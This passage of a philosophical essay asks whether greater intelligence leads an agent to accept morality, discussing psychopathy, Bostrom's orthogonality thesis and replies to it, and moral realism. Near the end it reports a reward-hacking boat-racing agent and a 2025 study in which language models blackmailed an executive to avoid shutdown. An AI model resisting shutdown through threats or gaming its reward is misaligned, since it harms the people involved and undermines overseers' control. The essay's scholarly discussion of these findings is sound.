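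If we define "insane" to include rejecting morality, calling the refuser insane only repeats that he rejects morality. The word can still do harm, because it suggests that a doctor has found something wrong with him and that nobody need listen to his arguments. Hare's psychopathy checklist is partly circular in the same way, because some of its items concern delinquency and crime. If a man's crimes raise his score, the score can't fully explain them.

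Defining a disorder by its symptoms isn't always circular. Doctors diagnose depression from low mood, poor sleep and loss of appetite, without a blood test. The diagnosis is informative because these symptoms tend to occur together, so a doctor who hears about some of them can predict others and has some idea of which treatments might help. Calling the refuser "insane" would be informative in the same way if its refusal came with other problems that one could look for separately.

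Several kinds of evidence could support the diagnosis without relying on the refusal itself:

* **Delusions.** The refuser might believe that the sick strangers are actors, and keep believing it after visiting the hospital.
* **Problems with its own affairs.** It might forget appointments, fail to learn from its losses, or wreck the holiday it wanted so much.
* **A sudden change with a physical cause.** In 2003 Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow described a schoolteacher who developed a sexual interest in children at about the age of 40. Doctors found a large tumour in the front of his brain. The interest disappeared after surgeons removed the tumour, came back when it regrew, and disappeared again after a second operation.
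* **Insensitivity to every kind of reason.** It might go on refusing when giving the money away would also get it a better holiday.

A physical difference alone doesn't show that a refuser is ill. The flat cortisol response in Cima and colleagues' study is independent of the men's moral answers, which makes it more useful than another item about crime. But an even-tempered bomb-disposal officer might have the same response. Any two people who think differently presumably also differ somewhere in their brains, so a scan that could tell refusers from other people wouldn't show which group had the disorder. To show that the refuser is ill, one would have to link the difference to the loss of an ability that can be described without mentioning agreement with morality.

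Even if the refuser had a disorder, that would not settle whether the refuser was right. People with depression can have good objections to utilitarianism. If the disorder affected how the refuser formed a judgement, we would have a reason to distrust that judgement, but a critic would still have to answer any objection the refuser raised.

### Agents with no impairment

As described, the refuser has none of these signs. It understands the arguments, knows the facts and can organise a fortnight abroad. We can learn little about such an agent from studies of psychopaths, because the participants usually have several problems at once. A man may be callous, impulsive, poorly educated and bad at learning from punishment, and any of these might contribute to his immoral behaviour. The participants also aren't always intelligent. Only seven of the psychopaths in Cima and colleagues' study had IQ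 scores on record, and their average was about 82.

A single person who understood morality but didn't care about it, and had no other deficit, would show that an unimpaired refuser is possible. Evidence from humans could hardly show that one is impossible, though. If every psychopath turned out to have a serious problem with planning, this might be a fact about human brains, in which the same regions help with planning and with concern for other people. An agent with a different kind of mind might plan well without that concern. Wonderly reports Paul Litton's view that anyone capable of rational self-government can also understand moral considerations and act on them. Even if he is right, a refuser could have this ability and decline to use it.

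What counts as a disorder may also depend on what is normal for a species. The philosopher Jerome Wakefield proposed in 1992 that a condition is a disorder only if it is harmful and some mechanism in the person fails to do what it evolved to do. A human with no concern for others might have a disorder in this sense, since humans evolved to live in groups and care about some of their companions. Harman's beings from outer space, who never had any concern for human life, would not have one, because nothing in them has stopped working. They could be dangerous, and mistaken about their reasons if there are external reasons, without having a disorder. But the psychologist Linda Mealey suggested in 1995 that natural selection may have kept a small number of psychopaths in the human population because a few cheats can do well among people who trust each other. If she was right, their indifference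 may not be a malfunction either.

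## Whether greater intelligence leads an agent to accept morality

The refuser is intelligent, but a far more intelligent agent might see something in the case for act utilitarianism that the refuser has missed, and give the money away. Philosophers have discussed this possibility mainly in connection with artificial intelligence (AI), because they want to know whether machines much more intelligent than humans would be safe.

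### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, denies that intelligence guarantees good goals. He argues that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal, which is a goal the agent pursues for its own sake and not as a means to something else. For example, one possible agent wants only to count the grains of sand on an island, and another wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom calls this claim the orthogonality thesis because he treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary".

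By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use this skill to pursue any goal, including counting grains of sand. Bostrom says "more or less" to allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

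The orthogonality thesis is easiest to defend if Hume was right that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, since no discovery about morality could then move an agent that lacked a suitable desire. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override the motivation its moral beliefs gave it. It might become extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Or its mind might be so alien that it contained nothing like human beliefs and desires. Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. Bostrom takes no position on whether this man is irrational, since the man could be excellent at planning even if he is.

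Parfit could therefore accept the orthogonality thesis. Even a sound version of Gewirth's proof might not refute the thesis, because an agent could contradict itself about morality, as Nozick's immoral man does, and still be consistent about everything its plans require. Dung thinks a critic of it would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities.

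### Possible, likely and mistaken

Bostrom's thesis implies only that a highly intelligent agent with no moral goals is possible, not that such an agent is likely or that it would be right to reject morality. A brilliant geologist could believe that the earth is six thousand years old, but this is unlikely, and the geologist would be mistaken. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people who worry about AI sometimes defend the modest claim that hostile AI is possible and then write as if they had shown it to be likely.

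How likely an intelligent agent is to reject morality depends on how people build it and what happens as it learns. Whether it would be making a mistake is a separate question, which turns on whether there are external reasons. If Parfit is right that there are, an agent that cares only about paperclips is mistaken about what matters, even if most intelligent agents turn out to be like that. On Street's view, such an agent need not be mistaken, even if nobody ever manages to build one.

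### Reconsidering one's goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for intelligence in Bostrom's sense. They object to the way people use it in this argument:

1. AI far more intelligent than humans is a realistic prospect, and humans could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So such an AI might destroy humanity.

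Müller and Cannon think step 1 is about general intelligence, which includes everything humans can do with their minds, whereas step 2 is true only of instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching goals one already has. Humans can ask whether their goals are worth having, and sometimes they change them. Someone brought up to care only about counting sand could come to think there are better things to do. Müller and Cannon would expect an agent that exceeded humans in every way to be able to do this too.

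Müller and Cannon question whether instrumental intelligence is dangerous by itself. Existing programs play the board game Go far better than any human but threaten nobody, because they consider only the board. To be dangerous, a program would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. It is unclear why a program that could realise these things couldn't also realise that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

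In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that the program could consider these ideas without accepting them. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because it isn't. Similarly, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the program will correctly deny that keeping a promise is better when it makes no difference to winning. But if it means "causes less suffering", the program may agree that keeping the promise is better and not care. Dung similarly argues that a machine might answer moral questions better than any human and write the best papers on ethics, yet have no motive to do what it correctly identifies as right. Müller and Cannon also consider this possibility, but regard it as an extra assumption that needs a defence.

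An agent also usually has a reason to keep its final goals. Dung's example is someone who wants his football team to win. If he lost this desire, he might join the other side, which would be bad for the team. Häggström imagines an AI with the goal of making paperclips that considers switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would lead to. An exception would be if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the first AI adopted the new goal, and promised to maintain a heap of a hundred quadrillion paperclips if it did. The first AI would then have a good reason, by its own standard, to stop caring about paperclips.

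Humans don't seem to work like this, because they sometimes change what they care about most. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise, or that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect. The first suggestion is not very convincing, since parents don't care about their children only as a means to food. Häggström's argument also assumes that an intelligent agent can have a fixed final goal at all, which is part of what it is meant to show. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the AI couldn't rise above paperclips, he answered that an AI that did so had never really had paperclips as its final goal. He admits that there is "a bit of circularity" in this.

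Müller and Cannon are probably right that a highly intelligent agent could reconsider its goals, but the ability to change goals doesn't determine how they will change. An aid worker who has seen many famines may think carefully about her life and end up caring less about strangers. To show that greater intelligence would improve an agent's goals, one must explain why better thinking should lead it to care about the right things.

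### Whether moral learning is separable from other learning

One such reason might come from how intelligent agents learn. *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (Railton, 2020) describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features of a situation and respond appropriately. In a passage that Dung quotes, Railton suggests this capacity may share a root with the capacity to respond to evidence. If it does, engineers might be unable to remove it from a highly intelligent system without seriously damaging its ability to solve problems.

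A child who is learning to predict other people, for instance, has to learn what hurts them and when they will feel cheated. The same experiences may teach the child to mind when these things happen. Railton's suggestion is about how intelligent systems would normally develop. He doesn't claim that an intelligent system without ethical sensitivity is impossible, so his suggestion could be correct even if the orthogonality thesis is true.

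Dung replies, as he does to Müller and Cannon, that being good at moral reasoning doesn't imply being motivated by it. This doesn't fully answer Railton, whose "sensitivity" includes responding appropriately to ethically relevant features as well as noticing them. If people can't learn to notice these features without also learning to respond to them, moral understanding and moral motivation will usually occur together, even though either can exist without the other.

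The evidence from humans that greater intelligence leads an agent to accept morality is weak. Railton cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths, but later research suggests that their moral judgements differ only slightly from other people's. Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. But many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they needed no special moral insight to see the danger. Two Nobel laureates in physics, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, publicly supported Hitler as early as 1924. Even if intelligence and decency are correlated in humans, the reason may be something about human childhoods that doesn't apply to machines.

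### Petersen on learning a complicated goal

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, gives a more detailed argument that intelligent machines might become moral as they learn. He begins with a practical problem, which is that even "make as many paperclips as possible" is a vague instruction. It isn't clear whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold any paper, or ones so flimsy that they would snap. Human goals such as justice are much harder to define. From there, his argument goes roughly as follows:

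1. Programmers can't fully specify a complicated final goal in advance, so the machine has to learn what its goal is.
2. It can't learn this by finding out which version of the goal serves some further goal, because the further goal would then be its real final goal. It has to look for the version that fits best with its other aims and its beliefs about the world.
3. This kind of coherence includes cooperating with one's future self. Someone who has to plot against his future self, as a man with Future Tuesday Indifference might to stop himself from cancelling an operation, is incoherent.
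4. Engineers can copy, split and alter software, so there is no sharp line between the machine's future self and another machine that continues its project. It should therefore cooperate with both.
5. The machine is also continuing a project that its designers began, so it should take their goals into account. They presumably wanted paperclips that people could use.
6. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's, so it should look for coherence among everyone's goals.
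7. Looking for coherence among everyone's goals is moral reasoning, or something very close to it.

Steps 5 and 6 are the least convincing. To find out what its instructions mean, the machine may have to study what its designers wanted, but it can treat their wishes as evidence without adopting them. A man may know that his parents had him so that someone would take over the farm, and still become a dentist. Step 6 also overlooks that two things can be different without a sharp line between them, as a hill and a valley are. Even if the machine did take everyone's goals into account, coherence wouldn't determine how much weight to give each of them. Gibbard's Caligula takes other people's wishes into account in order to frustrate them, and his attitudes seem coherent. Petersen himself cites Caligula as a reason not to assume that coherence alone makes an agent moral. He hopes that coherence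 combined with a machine's beliefs about copying and personal identity will do so.

Petersen gives his conclusion a probability of about 30%. He also accepts that if programmers could define a simple goal precisely, for example by specifying the exact alloy, shape and size of a paperclip, the machine might have nothing to learn about its goal, and his argument wouldn't apply. The argument may not apply to the refuser either. The refuser might have to work out what sort of holiday it wants, but it can do that by thinking about beaches and mountains, without considering what the sick strangers want.

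### The argument from moral realism

Häggström discusses another route from intelligence to morality in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019) and in his reply to Müller and Cannon. It can be stated as follows:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.
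4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent will act morally.

Häggström calls the three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical about them but thinks we should give them some probability. Some of the views they involve are fairly popular. According to Dung, 65.35% of metaethicists in the 2020 PhilPapers Survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 41.18% accepted or leaned towards judgement internalism. If these views were statistically independent, about 27% of metaethicists would favour both. But Dung points out that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real proportion is probably lower.

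Even realism and internalism together aren't enough for step 3, which requires the agent to act. Most internalists allow other desires to outweigh moral motivation. An AI that was slightly moved by the wrongness of turning people into paperclips, but moved much more by its love of paperclips, would still turn them into paperclips.

Even if greater intelligence leads an AI to accept morality, that might not be reassuring. An AI that accepts act utilitarianism, for example, may be as dangerous to us as one that rejects it. Häggström describes a possibility that Bostrom raises in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose hedonistic act utilitarians are correct that the right act is always the one that produces the greatest surplus of pleasure over suffering. An AI that knew this and acted on it would try to turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human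 brains are not very efficient at producing pleasure, so it would replace us too. Bostrom suggests that we might keep the Milky Way for ourselves and let the AI use the rest of the accessible universe to produce pleasure.

#### Withholding the name "moral judgement"

Dung replies more generally that internalism limits how we can describe a machine's state of mind, but not what the machine can do. If a machine announces that killing is wrong and then, without hesitating, kills everyone to make paperclips, internalism implies only that the announcement wasn't a genuine moral judgement, as with the unmoved professor of moral philosophy.

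However, this reply seems to conflict with the idea that the machine is superintelligent. As Häggström notes, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, and morality seems to be one of these domains. If moral judgements are beliefs and the machine can't make them, it has no moral knowledge, and an ordinary child who sincerely believes that killing is wrong knows something the machine doesn't. A defender of the argument could say that the machine therefore isn't superintelligent, and that a real superintelligence would have the missing knowledge and act on it.

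Dung could accept this and point out that the defender has only refused to apply another label to the machine. The machine can still plan, invent and persuade better than any human. It can also identify which acts cause suffering or break promises, and predict which ones people will condemn. Internalism alone doesn't rule out such a machine. The defender would also have to show that becoming excellent at all these things gives a system the beliefs that would motivate it.

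Externalists and noncognitivists can both accept that an agent might know everything and still not care about morality. But if there are moral truths, and believing them necessarily motivates, then an agent who is completely indifferent to morality must lack some knowledge. That lack would matter to whether the agent is mistaken in rejecting morality. It wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom defines it, because an agent could be better than every human at planning and prediction without knowing everything.

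### Evidence from artificial systems

Dung thinks the way engineers currently build AI gives some support to the orthogonality thesis. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward, such as points in a game, and the system gradually changes its behaviour to collect more of it. They can train systems to become very good at collecting almost any reward that doesn't come too rarely. In 2016 the AI company OpenAI described a system it had trained on a boat-racing game. The system learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Becoming better at earning points didn't make it any more likely to race properly.

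Playing a boat-racing game requires far less than general intelligence, and Dung leaves open whether engineers could use any reward they liked to train a system that can solve a wide range of real problems. If only some rewards would work, intelligence might limit goals indirectly. He also thinks his reasoning may not extend to systems trained in other ways, partly because their final goals are harder to identify.

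Developers first train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict text, much of it written by humans. They then use methods such as reinforcement learning to make the models' answers more acceptable to people. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite research from 2025 and 2026 in which more capable models tended to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to developers' efforts to make models safe, not to intelligence itself, and say that capable models without this training do not show the same agreement.

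Giving good moral answers is also different from behaving well. In a 2025 study with Anthropic, another AI company, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 language models in fictional office scenarios. In one, a model with access to a company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In one version, five leading models did so in 79% to 96% of trials. Some of them wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead with it.

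This resembles knowing what is right and not caring, but there are other explanations. The researchers deliberately left the models few alternatives, and the models may have treated the scenario as fiction. A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to what caused its behaviour. Because the models learn from human writing, they may have picked up both the condemnation of blackmail and the habit of resorting to blackmail under threat.

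In any case, such studies reveal little about whether an ideal agent, with no conflicts among its attitudes, would reject morality, or whether it would be mistaken to. A language model that condemns blackmail and then commits it may be inconsistent in a way that a more rational agent wouldn't be, and one that behaves perfectly may do so only because its developers trained it to. An internalist could also deny that these models make moral judgements. The study is still some evidence that systems can give correct moral answers and act against them, which supports Dung's warning about machines that resemble present ones.

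### What people expect of intelligent machines

Many people seem to expect intelligence and morality to go together. Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with about 3,900 participants, mainly in Britain. In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, and were told that experts had rated the agent's intelligence as either extremely high or very low. Participants expected both Tom and OmegaAI to be more moral when they were described as more intelligent.

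The earlier participants might have meant only that an intelligent agent would understand morality better. To find out, Myers and Everett defined intelligence for later participants as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, which is close to Bostrom's definition. The researchers then asked separately about moral competence, such as understanding moral norms and predicting harm, and moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harming them.

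In one of these studies, 362 people rated an agent of low intelligence and rated it again after reading that a breakthrough had made it superhumanly intelligent. The breakthrough was a pill for Tom, a man, and an advance in machine learning for OmegaAI. Ratings of moral competence rose about equally for both, but ratings of moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. Participants therefore expected intelligence to improve the machine's motives more than the man's.

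In the last study, 365 people said directly how much they thought the breakthrough would change the agent. They expected OmegaAI to become more motivated to act morally and more trustworthy, but also more dangerous. Across the nine studies, intelligence had an inconsistent effect on how dangerous people thought the AI would be.

Myers and Everett describe these expectations as a "moral illusion" of intelligence, and they worry that people will trust capable machines too much. But the participants didn't necessarily reject the orthogonality thesis, since someone can expect an intelligent machine to be moral while accepting that an immoral one is possible. Myers and Everett acknowledge that the thesis is compatible with a correlation between intelligence and morality. The participants may also have assumed that a company would build a powerful AI to behave well, although the description of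 the breakthrough mentioned only the AI's intelligence.

People also inferred intelligence from morality. When Myers and Everett described an agent as low in morality, participants rated it as less intelligent, especially if it was human. Someone who disapproves of the refuser's holiday may therefore assume too quickly that the refuser hasn't understood the arguments.
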